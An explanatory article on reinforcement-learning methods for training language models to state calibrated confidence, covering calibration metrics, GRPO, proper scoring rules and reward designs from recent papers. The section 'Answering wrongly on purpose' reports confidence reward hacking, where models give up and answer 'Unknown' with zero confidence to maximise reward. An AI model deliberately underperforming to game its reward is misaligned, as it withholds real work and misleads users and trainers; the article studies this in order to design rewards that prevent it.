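# Training language models to state calibrated confidence with reinforcement learning: rewards, targets and collapsed uncertainty scales

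## Stated confidence, calibration and reinforcement learning

A language model's answers read much the same whether they are right or wrong. Confidence calibration aims to fix this by having the model state a confidence with each answer that matches how often answers given that confidence are right. A reader can then move on from an answer marked 95% but check one marked 40%. Much recent work on the problem uses reinforcement learning, in which a program scores what the model writes and training makes high-scoring text more likely.

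*Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) gives an example in which someone asks a model what 952 − 55 is. The model writes 897 and adds "Confidence: 61%", which is a stated confidence of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some researchers ask instead for stated uncertainty, which is one minus the confidence, here 0.39.

Another way to measure a model's confidence is to sample several answers to the same question and see how often they agree. *SAGE* (Shi, Zhang and Ye, 2026) does this with 20 samples per question. On mathematics problems, each sample may run to 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), for a total of up to about 10,000 tokens per question. Stating a confidence number adds only a handful of tokens to the answer. Repeated sampling may still be necessary to build the training data, but *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication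 and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (Steyvers, Belem and Smyth, 2025) points out that it is no longer needed once training ends.

Another option is to use the probabilities that the model assigns to its own tokens. This needs access to the model's internals, which many commercial services do not give. Token probabilities also depend on how a claim is worded as well as on the model's confidence in it. Lin, Hilton and Evans note that a claim with ten possible phrasings may have a low probability in each, even if the model has no doubt about the claim.

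A model's stated confidence is unreliable because the model generates the number like any other text. Ordinary training doesn't tie the number to the chance that the answer is right, and models not trained for calibration tend to state one of a few high values whatever the question.

### Measuring a stated confidence on ten answers

Suppose a model answers ten questions, gets six right, and uses three confidence values.

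| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |

A model is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with confidence p, a share p is correct. This model is close to calibrated at 0.3 and 0.6 but overconfident at 0.9. Discrimination is a separate property that measures how well the stated confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones.

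Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the calibration gap. It groups answers into bins by confidence, takes the absolute difference between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, and averages these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. In this example, ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.07 + 0.3 × 0.03, or 0.09, but the result depends on the choice of bins. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) uses ten, which would keep the three confidence values separate. The same ten answers give 0.05 with two bins split at 0.5, and 0.03 with a single bin, because overconfidence at one value offsets underconfidence at another when they share a bin.

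The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), computed without bins. Lower is better. A right answer at 0.9 scores 0.01 and a wrong one scores 0.81. The ten answers average 0.219. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule: a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) and Spearman's rank correlation measure discrimination. AUROC is the probability that a randomly picked right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half. The six right and four wrong answers here make 24 pairs, which score 16.5 points in total, so AUROC is 16.5/24, or 0.69. Confidence assigned at random would score 0.5 on average. Spearman's rank correlation is the ordinary correlation between the ranks of confidence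 and the ranks of correctness, which is 0.34 here. It is better suited to cases where the quantity compared with confidence can take many values, such as the share of twenty samples that were right.

Now compare the toy model with three others that give the same ten answers and differ only in the number they attach.

| Model | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The toy model | 0.090 | 0.219 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
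| Always writes 0.6 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 | undefined |
| Always writes 0.9 | 0.300 | 0.330 | 0.50 | undefined |
| The toy model with every value halved | 0.285 | 0.295 | 0.69 | 0.34 |

A model that always states its average accuracy as its confidence has a perfect ECE, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check because every answer gets the same number. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* and therefore report AUROC alongside ECE. Halving every confidence value from a calibrated model preserves the ranking of its answers, but the values no longer match its accuracy.

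The Brier score responds to both faults. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard decomposition into a base term that depends only on accuracy, plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for telling easy cases from hard ones. For the toy model this is 0.240 + 0.011 − 0.032 = 0.219. For the constant 0.6, the penalty and credit are both zero, so the score is 0.240. This base term, accuracy times one minus accuracy, is a useful baseline for any published Brier score. A model that does not beat it would have scored at least as well by stating its average accuracy every time. Such a model's confidence values may still rank cases usefully. Halving the toy model's values, for example, worsens its Brier score to 0.295, above the constant's 0.240, but leaves its AUROC at 0.69.

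*SaySelf* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses the name ECE for a formula with no bins, the average gap between each answer's confidence and its 0-or-1 outcome. On the toy set, that formula gives 0.48 for the calibrated constant 0.6 and 0.40 for a model that always writes 1.0, so the overconfident constant gets the better score. Values from this formula are not comparable with binned ECE.

### How a reward changes what the model writes

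Reinforcement learning for language models mostly uses policy gradients. The "policy" is the model itself, seen as a source of random responses. In a typical round of training, the model writes several responses to the same question, each with an answer and a stated confidence. A program scores each response. The training procedure subtracts the group's average score from each response's score to get that response's advantage. It then adjusts the model's parameters to make responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

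The most common version is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second model of about the same size to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that second model and uses the group's own average as the expectation. For a group of G responses with rewards R₁ to R_G, the advantage of response i is

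Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / (std(R) + ε)

where std(R) is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group and ε is a tiny constant that, as *OR Else* (2026) explains, prevents division by zero when all the rewards are equal. In the standard form every token in a response gets the same advantage, from the first step of the reasoning to the confidence at the end. GRPO also clips the update, which takes away the benefit of moving a token's probability far from its old value in one go.

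A model might answer a question four times, get it wrong each time, and state confidences of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. If the reward is minus the squared gap between the confidence and the outcome, which is 0 for a wrong answer, the rewards are −0.81, −0.81, −0.64 and −0.16, with a mean of −0.605. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation (0.27) gives advantages of −0.77, −0.77, −0.13 and +1.67. Training will therefore make 0.4 more likely on this question and 0.9 less likely.

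The true chance of success on this question may be close to zero, and a stated confidence of 0.1 would have earned more than 0.4. But no response stated 0.1, so this round does not directly reward it. If all four responses had stated 0.9, all four advantages would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the round, however wrong 0.9 was.

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards, so a group whose rewards differ slightly gets advantages as large as a group whose rewards differ a lot (until the differences shrink to the size of ε). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that, with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards, this gives more weight to questions whose answers are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. In a group of eight answers, a single right answer has an advantage of 2.65, whereas if four are right, each of those has an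 advantage of 1.

### Three sources for the target

In the example above, the reward compared the stated confidence with a single outcome. Other targets are possible, and most of the methods differ in which one they use.

Suppose we sample twenty answers to 952 − 55 from a model, and twelve are 887, five are 897 (the correct answer), and three are something else. Consider a response of 887.

- With one outcome as the target, the response's stated confidence should be 0, because 887 is wrong. A response that said 897 would have a target of 1. Damani and colleagues train on this kind of target.
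- With the success rate as the target, both responses should state 0.25, because five of the twenty samples are right. Wang and colleagues compute a success rate from 50 samples per question and mix it with the single outcome.
- With agreement as the target, both should state something like 0.60, the share of the most common answer. Shi and colleagues use a more elaborate measure of how far the samples disagree, and they train the model to state uncertainty, but the idea is the same.

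The single outcome and the success rate both require an answer key. Agreement does not, so it is attractive where no key exists. However, a model can agree with itself and still be wrong, as in the example, where it fairly consistently gives the wrong answer, 887. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a model "may be stable but wrong". Steyvers and colleagues, who train by imitation rather than reinforcement, measure agreement, look up how often answers with that much agreement are right, and use that accuracy as the label. This method needs an answer key only to convert agreement into accuracy.

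The word "hard" is confusing in this literature because it has two senses. A hard target can only be 0 or 1, as with a single outcome, while a soft target can lie anywhere between. "Hard" can also describe a disagreement measure that counts two different answers, such as 52 and 53, as having nothing in common. Other measures count them as partly alike if the responses around them read alike. Shi and colleagues use "hard" in this second sense, called hard answer separation, to name a variant of their method. A target built with hard separation is still a soft target, because it summarises a group of samples and can take values such as 0.2 or 0.7.

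### From fine-tuning to joint training

Lin, Hilton and Evans had GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, answer about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems. They then fine-tuned it to state, after each answer, its measured accuracy on that type of problem. These labels were crude, since an easy product such as 10 × 10 would get a low confidence because most two-digit multiplications were hard for GPT-3. On new problems with several valid answers, the fine-tuned model had a mean squared error (the Brier score times 100) of 22.0, against 34.1 for a constant confidence carried over from training. On multiplication and division, it did no better than the constant, with an error of 15.5 against 15.3. They called this supervised approach "less principled and flexible" than reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule, but chose it because it was easier to run through OpenAI's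 interface.

Two years later, Xu and colleagues used reinforcement learning in SaySelf. They also began with supervised training, sampling 100 responses for each of 90,000 questions and labelling a correct answer with the share of samples that agreed with it. They discarded questions with no correct response, so the supervised data contained no wrong answers, and the model could learn to give low confidence to errors only in the next stage. That stage used PPO with a Brier-type reward. *Scaling with Confidence* (2026) places SaySelf among methods that reward calibration but not accuracy, which risks teaching a model to give wrong answers with low confidence.

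Reinforcement learning had become the usual way to train models to reason, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns the same reward as a well-founded answer, and *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that this reward makes models overconfident. In 2025, Damani and colleagues added a Brier term to the correctness reward to train for both correctness and calibration. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) write in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that, to their knowledge, this was the first success at training reasoning and calibration together.

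They tested Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. After training on correctness alone, the model was right 63.0% of the time, with an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, the same figures it would get by stating 1.0 after every answer. After joint training, it was right 62.1% of the time, with an ECE of 0.03, a Brier score of 0.21 and an AUROC of 0.69. Stating 0.62 after every answer would have given a Brier score of about 0.24. So most of the fall from 0.37 to 0.21 could be achieved by lowering average confidence to match accuracy, and the remaining 0.02 or 0.03 reflects the model assigning higher confidence to answers that are more likely to be right.

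By September 2026, Wang and colleagues had compared five reinforcement-learning methods for training stated confidence on one model, Qwen3-8B. Four train reasoning and confidence together. The fifth, ReDoubt, first trains the model to answer, then trains only its confidence.

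## Reward functions and the number each one pays for

A reward for stated confidence depends on how far the stated number is from the target. Squared error and absolute error both measure this distance, but they can lead a model to state very different numbers for the same answer.

### Squared error, absolute error and the median

Suppose a model's answer is right with probability p and the model states confidence c. With a hard target, the squared error is (1 − c)² if the answer is right and c² if it is wrong, so the expected squared error is

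p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

The first term does not depend on c, and the second is zero only at c = p. The absolute error is 1 − c for a right answer and c for a wrong one, so its expected value is

p(1 − c) + (1 − p)c = p + (1 − 2p)c

This is a straight line in c. If p is above 0.5, the line falls all the way to c = 1, and if p is below 0.5 it is lowest at c = 0. For p = 0.7 the expected errors are:

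| Stated confidence | Squared error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Squared error is a proper scoring rule, so a model that minimises its expected value states 0.7 when its answer has a 70% chance of being correct. Absolute error is not a proper scoring rule, and a model that minimises it states 1 for the same answer.

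Squared error and absolute error are lowest at the same confidence if the target is a fixed soft value. If the target is always 0.7, both are zero at c = 0.7. They can differ when the target varies between cases that the model cannot tell apart. Suppose five questions look equally hard to the model, and their targets are 0.2, 0.4, 0.9, 1 and 1. Squared error is lowest at the mean, 0.7. Absolute error is lowest at the median, 0.9, because raising c slightly reduces the error on every target above c and increases it by the same amount on every target below, so raising c helps as long as more targets lie above it than below. Hard targets are an extreme case because each one is either 0 or 1. If the outcome is 1 in 70% of cases, squared error is lowest at c = 0.7 and absolute error is lowest at c = 1.

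*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* uses the absolute error between the stated confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy. Tan and colleagues object that this is not a proper scoring rule, because absolute error rewards stating the median of the target rather than its mean. The bias may be small on a single question. If the target were a plain success rate over eight samples, each right with probability 0.7, the median would be 0.75. The bias can be larger across questions that the model cannot tell apart, as with the five questions above.

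### A logarithmic reward for the confidence alone

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses a logarithmic scoring rule, which is proper, as squared error is. For a stated confidence c, it gives a reward of ln(c) if the answer is right and ln(1 − c) if it is wrong. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is p ln(c) + (1 − p) ln(1 − c). Its slope with respect to c, p/c − (1 − p)/(1 − c), is zero only at c = p, where the expected reward is highest.

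The two rules have the same optimum but penalize deviations from it differently. If an answer has probability p = 0.7 of being right, stating 0.9 instead of 0.7 lowers the expected reward by 0.04 under squared error, and stating 0.99 lowers it by 0.08. Under the logarithmic rule the reductions are 0.15 and 0.78, and stating 1 makes the expected reward negative infinity. To keep the reward finite, Bani-Harouni and colleagues clip the confidence to between 0.001 and 0.999. Their model states a whole number from 0 to 10, so the clipping only affects the two ends of the scale. A stated 10 counts as 0.999, and it earns a higher expected reward than a 9 only if the answer is more than 97.8% likely to be right. Under squared error the threshold would be 95%.

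In their training, the model first writes an answer, which then stays fixed, and PPO adjusts only the confidence that follows. They tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, and accuracy stayed at 63.1%. Using the agreement among ten sampled answers as the confidence score gave an ECE of 0.113 and an AUROC of 0.82. A probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations) had a slightly lower ECE, 0.019, but also a lower AUROC, 0.82.

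The gains partly carried over to other questions. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115 without further training. On CommonsenseQA, ECE did not improve (0.282 before and 0.293 after), although AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64. Qwen2.5-7B, trained on TriviaQA with the same reward, reached a high AUROC of 0.89 but still had an ECE of 0.130. A proper reward makes the calibrated number the best one to state, but training may not teach the model to state it.

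### Correctness plus the Brier score

Damani and colleagues call their joint training method RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). With the Brier term included, a right answer earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −c². The expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) − (c − p)² = p² − (c − p)²

Both parts of their theorem follow from this expression. For any given answer, the expected reward is highest at c = p. Among answers with calibrated confidence, it is highest for the answer most likely to be right, because p² rises with p. So in theory, maximizing the reward does not require giving up accuracy for calibration.

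The HotpotQA run used 20,000 training questions, with none, one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer removed. RLCR had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.03, compared with 0.07 for a separate 7-billion-parameter classifier trained to judge the correctness-only model's answers. Using the average probability of the answer's tokens as the confidence score gave the highest AUROC, 0.72 compared with 0.69 for RLCR, but an ECE of 0.36. On mathematics, RLCR reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10.

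The models trained on HotpotQA were also tested on six other datasets. RLCR's ECE averaged 0.21 on these, against 0.46 after correctness-only training and 0.40 for the untrained model. An ECE of 0.21 is still large, but the stated confidences carried some information on unfamiliar tasks. RLCR's average Brier score was 0.21, while a model with the same average accuracy, 56.2%, would have scored 0.25 by stating 0.56 every time.

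In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) later retrained RLCR on mathematics problems and got weaker results from the same kind of model. Across six mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B had an ECE of 0.22, an AUROC of 0.58 and a Brier score of 0.25. Its Brier score would have been the same if it had always stated its average accuracy. Qwen3-8B did better, with an AUROC of 0.76 and a Brier score of 0.17, compared with 0.22 if it had always stated its average accuracy. Both models were somewhat less accurate than after correctness-only training.

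Lee and Lee propose a change to the reward. Their model states two numbers, a confidence a in the answer and a confidence r in the reasoning. From the RLCR reward they subtract a multiple of (a − r)² if the answer is right and a multiple of r² if it is wrong. They intend this to discourage high confidence in answers that rest on doubtful reasoning, but it also changes the best number to state. If both multiples equal λ, the expected reward is highest when r = pa and

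a = p / (1 + λp(1 − p))

For p = 0.7 and λ = 0.5, an answer confidence of 0.63 maximizes the expected reward. The reward is not proper, because it rewards understating confidence.

Understating confidence may help on unfamiliar tasks, where Lee and Lee find that RLCR still leaves models overconfident. On tasks outside mathematics, their reward lowered the ECE of Qwen2.5-7B from 0.20 to 0.16 but left AUROC at 0.54, as would be expected if the model had simply lowered all its confidence scores by the same amount. On Qwen3-8B, AUROC also rose, from 0.66 to 0.69, which a uniform shift cannot explain.

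### Deriving the reward from abstention thresholds

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive the RLCR reward in a different way. They start from a quiz that Kalai and colleagues proposed, in which the model may decline to answer. A right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t), for some threshold t. Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining exactly when p, the probability that the answer is right, is above t. At t = 0.8, for example, a wrong answer scores −4, so an answer with p = 0.7 has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, and the model should abstain.

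Wu and colleagues first tried putting the threshold, t, in the prompt. They drew t at random for each training question, told Qwen3-4B-Instruct the scoring rule, and rewarded it by that rule. This failed. The share of questions the model refused hardly depended on t, and it refused too often even at t = 0, where a wrong answer carries no penalty.

They then had the model state a confidence c and left the decision to a fixed rule, which abstains whenever c is below t. A single response now has a score at every threshold, and the reward is the average of these scores. Before averaging, they rescale the payoffs to 1 for a right answer, 2t − 1 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. This keeps the payoffs bounded, and the break-even point is still p = t. If all thresholds count equally, the averages are

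- right answer: c + ∫ (2t − 1) dt from c to 1 = 2c − c²
- wrong answer: −c + ∫ (2t − 1) dt from c to 1 = −c²

Since 2c − c² equals 1 − (1 − c)², this is exactly the RLCR reward.

The derivation also shows intuitively why the model should state p. If p is 0.7 and the model states 0.8, the rule also calls for answering at thresholds between 0.7 and 0.8, where answering is worse on average than abstaining. If the model states 0.6, the rule calls for abstaining at thresholds between 0.6 and 0.7, where answering would be better on average.

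Weighting the thresholds differently gives other proper scoring rules. Wu and colleagues also try weights proportional to 1/(t(1 − t)), which are largest near 0 and 1, and get a clipped logarithmic reward. The choice between squared error and the logarithm therefore depends on which thresholds matter most. A user who will act only on answers that are at least 99% likely to be right has more reason to want the logarithm.

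They trained on mathematics and tested on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 36.1% | 0.560 | 0.79 | 0.518 |
| Equal weights (Brier) | 39.5% | 0.177 | 0.90 | 0.161 |
| Weights near 0 and 1 (logarithmic) | 36.4% | 0.174 | 0.85 | 0.179 |

The calibration error here is a smoothed version of ECE without bins. Both rewards gave Brier scores well below the 0.23 or 0.24 that a constant confidence would give. We can't tell from the table which reward is better, because Wu and colleagues used PPO for the first and GRPO for the second.

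They describe calibration as a skill that transfers to new domains, and also tested the Brier-trained model on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. AUROC rose from 0.56 before training to 0.70, so the model ranked its answers better than before. But it was still far too confident. It got only 5.8% of the questions right, and its Brier score was 0.341, much worse than the 0.055 it would have got by stating a confidence of 0.06 every time.

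### Answering wrongly on purpose

A proper scoring rule is a bad reward on its own if training can change the answer as well as the confidence. Under the Brier score alone, a model with calibrated confidence has an expected reward of −p(1 − p), where p is the probability that its answer is correct. The reward reaches its maximum of 0 only when the model is certain that its answer is right or certain that it is wrong. Being certain of a wrong answer is easier, because the model can write "Unknown" for every question, state a confidence of 0 and get the maximum reward each time. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking.

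A bonus for correctness removes the problem if it is large enough. Suppose the reward is correctness minus k times the squared error. The best expected reward for a real attempt is then

p − kp(1 − p)

For k = 1 this is p², which is never negative. For k = 2 it is 2p² − p, which is negative whenever p is between 0 and 0.5. The table gives the best expected reward under four schemes. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0 under all of them.

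| Chance of being right | Brier alone | Correctness + Brier (k = 1) | Correctness + 2 × Brier (k = 2) | Correctness + logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

With k = 2, a model does better by giving up on any question where its chance of being correct is below 0.5. With the logarithmic score, that threshold is about 0.65. Tan and colleagues call these schemes Brier-2 and Log-1, and they call the k = 1 scheme, which is the RLCR reward, Brier-1.

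In part of this range, small improvements in the answer can still increase the expected reward. Under Brier-2, the best expected reward falls until p reaches 0.25, then rises. At p = 0.4 it is −0.08, and a slightly better answer would raise it, but giving up would immediately raise it to 0.

Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. Tan and colleagues show that a reward is non-hackable if and only if it meets three conditions.

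- The ratios f′(c)/(c − 1) and g′(c)/c are equal at every c. This makes the expected reward level off at c = p.
- Their common value is never positive, so that c = p is a maximum and not a minimum.
- As c approaches 0, a right answer still earns at least as much as a wrong one.

If the common value is negative everywhere, the only maximum is at c = p. Rewarding correctness alone meets the conditions with a ratio of zero. It gives the model no reason to answer wrongly, but the reward does not depend on the stated confidence.

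The third condition rules out hackable schemes. At c = 0, correctness plus k times the Brier score gives 1 − k for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so it meets the condition only if k is at most 1. The plain logarithm fails whatever the size of the bonus, because ln(c) has no lower limit as c approaches 0. Damani and colleagues showed that their theorem extends to bounded scoring rules but not to the logarithm. Clipping makes the logarithm bounded, and the clipped reward of Wu and colleagues gives 0 at the lowest confidence whether the answer is right or wrong, so it meets the third condition from that confidence up. The Rewarding Doubt reward does not meet it, but its training never rewards a change in the answer.

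Tan and colleagues also prove that the non-hackable rewards are exactly those one can build by averaging over abstention thresholds, as Wu and colleagues do, with an optional bonus for correctness.

They tested the theory on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with four datasets, and ran some of the rewards' comparisons on Qwen3-4B and Gemma 4 E2B as well. The datasets were two of mathematics problems (BigMath and the harder DeepMath-103K), HotpotQA, and a version of HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed from each question. In that version, "easy" questions keep both of the relevant paragraphs, "medium" questions keep one, and "hard" questions keep neither. The accuracies of the 3-billion-parameter model on it were:

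| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier-1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Brier-2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Log-1 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Training with only the Brier score or only the logarithm as the reward reduced accuracy to nearly zero on all four datasets. Under Brier-2, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy questions but more than half on hard ones, which fits the prediction that it stops trying to answer questions it is unlikely to get right. Log-1, which has a higher break-even point, reduced accuracy more. Late in training, the model sometimes wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

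The results on mathematics fit the theory less well. On BigMath, Brier-2 had almost no effect. Even on the hardest third of the problems, accuracy was 31.9%, compared with 32.3% under the correctness-only reward, although many of those problems must have been below the break-even point. On DeepMath-103K, accuracy under both Brier-2 and Log-1 fell to nearly zero at every level of difficulty, including on problems that the model would probably have answered correctly. The theory identifies the best policy, but a model that never gives up during training won't learn that giving up earns more reward, and one that learns this on hard problems may give up on all of them. Tan and colleagues leave open when hacking occurs in practice.

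The non-hackable rewards tested mostly kept accuracy close to that of correctness-only training. The clearest exception is the Brier-log hybrid, under which accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems was 33.1%, compared with 53.1% under correctness-only training. The theory guarantees that the model has nothing to gain by answering wrongly, but not that training will go equally well under every such reward.

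### Rewards that tolerate overconfidence or underconfidence

Two proper rewards can have the same optimal confidence but penalize overstatement and understatement differently. Under Brier-1, a model that misstates p, its true chance of being right, by 0.2 lowers its expected reward by 0.04 in either direction. The Brier-log hybrid gives a stated confidence c a reward of c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. With p = 0.7, stating 0.9 lowers the expected hybrid reward by 0.13, while stating 0.5 lowers it by 0.05. A model trained on the hybrid that is unsure of p should therefore state a confidence below its best estimate.

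Tan and colleagues construct two families of rewards around Brier-1. One makes overstatement cheaper than understatement, and the other does the reverse. Each has a parameter k that sets the strength of the effect. From the overconfident end to the underconfident end, the order is:

1. correctness only
2. the family that favours overconfidence, with larger k further towards this end
3. Brier-1
4. the family that favours underconfidence, with larger k further towards the other end
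5. the Brier-log hybrid

The correctness-only reward comes first because the overconfident family approaches it as k grows. It ignores the stated confidence, so it does not itself favour high numbers. A model trained on it is overconfident because the reward does not correct the high values the model already tends to state.

Bias was measured as accuracy minus average confidence after training with eight of these rewards. On all three models, rewards nearer the overconfident end tended to produce more overconfidence, except for Qwen3-4B on DeepMath-103K, where many responses broke the required format. On BigMath, the 3-billion-parameter model was well calibrated after training with either Brier-1 or the hybrid. It was still overconfident after training with the overconfident family's k = 1000 reward, even though the best number to state under that reward is also exactly p. When k is that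 large, the penalty for overstating confidence is so small that training gets little signal to correct it.

### Rewards for a gap between right and wrong answers

Another kind of reward increases with the gap between the model's confidence in right answers and its confidence in wrong ones. In its simplest form, the reward is c for a right answer and −c for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is (2p − 1)c, which equals minus the expected absolute error apart from a term that doesn't depend on c. The confidence that maximises it is therefore again 1 if p is above 0.5 and 0 if p is below. The reward is not proper, and a model that maximised it would state only these two values.

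A gap also doesn't measure the level of confidence. Stating 0.9 for right answers and 0.5 for wrong ones earns the same reward as stating 0.5 and 0.1. Tan and colleagues make a related objection to a reward based on the risk-coverage curve, which measures how accuracy changes as a model answers only the questions it is most confident about. That reward is not a proper scoring rule either.

*Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) uses a gap reward in a way that avoids most of this. Its method, RLCM, gets the confidence from a probe instead of from a number that the model writes.

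1. They cut the model's reasoning off at several points, make it answer several times from each point, and record the share of right answers.
2. The probe reads the model's internal state at each point and predicts that share.
3. Points where at least half of the answers were right count as good, and the others as bad.
4. The model's reward is 1 or −1 for its final answer, plus a small multiple of the gap between the probe's average confidence at good points and at bad points.

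The probe learns from a separate cross-entropy loss, which is the logarithmic score with the sign reversed and is therefore proper. This loss sets the scale of the probe's numbers, so the gap reward does not have to. The gap reward only changes the model, which can increase its reward by reasoning in a way that makes good and bad points easier for the probe to separate. The gap reward still puts some upward pressure on confidence, because when every point in a response is good, there is nothing to subtract and the reward rises with confidence.

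Wang and colleagues argue that matching confidence to correctness is a noisy goal that interferes with learning to reason. They argue that a confidence gap is easier to combine with that learning because only relative confidence matters. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, ECE was 0.091 with RLCM and 0.189 with RLCR, at similar accuracy. But the comparison is also between confidence read from a probe and confidence written as a number. RLCR was better on MATH-500, the easiest benchmark, with an ECE of 0.065 compared with 0.133 for RLCM, whose error came entirely from underconfidence.

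A second experiment is more informative, because all four of its variants use the same kind of probe. They differ in whether the reward is a Brier score or a gap, and in whether it applies only at the end of the reasoning or at points along the way. The ECEs were:

| Reward | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, end only | 0.200 | 0.224 | 0.317 |
| Gap, end only | 0.126 | 0.122 | 0.201 |
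| Brier, along the way | 0.100 | 0.064 | 0.171 |
| Gap, along the way (RLCM) | 0.068 | 0.061 | 0.123 |

The gap reward had the lower ECE in every comparison, but moving the Brier reward from the end to intermediate points helped more than replacing it with a gap reward. The "end only" gap reward uses a different formula, which rewards confidence in right answers but does not penalize confidence in wrong ones. If it were applied to a stated number, always stating 1 would maximize the reward. The "end only" gap reward also had the lowest accuracy of the four on all three benchmarks.

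Wang and colleagues report that RLCR's confidences covered a much narrower range than the probe's. They also tested a rule that stops the reasoning early once confidence is high enough. As they adjusted the rule, accuracy changed smoothly with RLCM but in steps with RLCR, because RLCR's written confidences took only a few distinct values. A probe outputs a continuous number whatever the reward, so this doesn't show that the Brier reward narrows the scale or that a gap reward widens it. Testing this would require applying both rewards to written confidences, for which the simple gap reward has its optimum at 0 and 1.

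## Targets from correctness: single outcomes, success rates and mixtures

RLCR compares the stated confidence with a hard target, the outcome of a single answer. GRPO already samples a group of answers to each question, so the group's success rate can serve as a soft target without extra sampling.

If each answer to a question has probability p of being right, both targets, the outcome of one answer and the success rate of n answers, have expected value p. But the single outcome has variance p(1 − p), while the success rate has variance p(1 − p)/n if the answers are independent. For p = 0.6 and n = 8, the variance is 0.24 for the single outcome and 0.03 for the success rate.

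### What the lower variance is worth

Suppose p is 0.6, four of the eight responses state 0.9 and the other four state 0.6, and the stated confidence is independent of whether the answer is right. Under squared error, the expected reward for stating 0.6 is 0.09 higher. By chance, though, the responses that state 0.9 get the higher average reward in 31% of rounds if the targets are single outcomes and in 11% if the target is the success rate. Using the success rate reduces the variance of the difference in average reward about fourfold rather than eightfold, because averaging over each group of four responses already removes some of the noise in single outcomes.

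Using the success rate as the target also makes it harder for a model to gain by answering wrongly on purpose. If five of the eight answers in a group are right, a deliberately wrong response that states a confidence of 0 has a squared error of 0.39, compared with 0 if the target were its own outcome. But if the model does this in every response, the success rate and the error both fall to 0, so the reward still needs a bonus for correctness.

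*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, which calls its method DCPO, has a proof that using success rates as targets reduces noise under absolute error. The slope of the absolute error is +1 when the stated confidence is above the target and −1 when it is below. With outcomes as targets and p = 0.6, the variance of this slope is 0.96. The proof gives a variance of zero for success rates, but only because it treats the success rate as exactly p. With eight samples, the success rate is above a stated confidence of 0.7 in 32% of groups, so the variance is 0.86. At a stated confidence of 0.9, the variance is 0.07. Success rates therefore reduce the noise a lot when the stated confidence is far from p, but very little when it is close.

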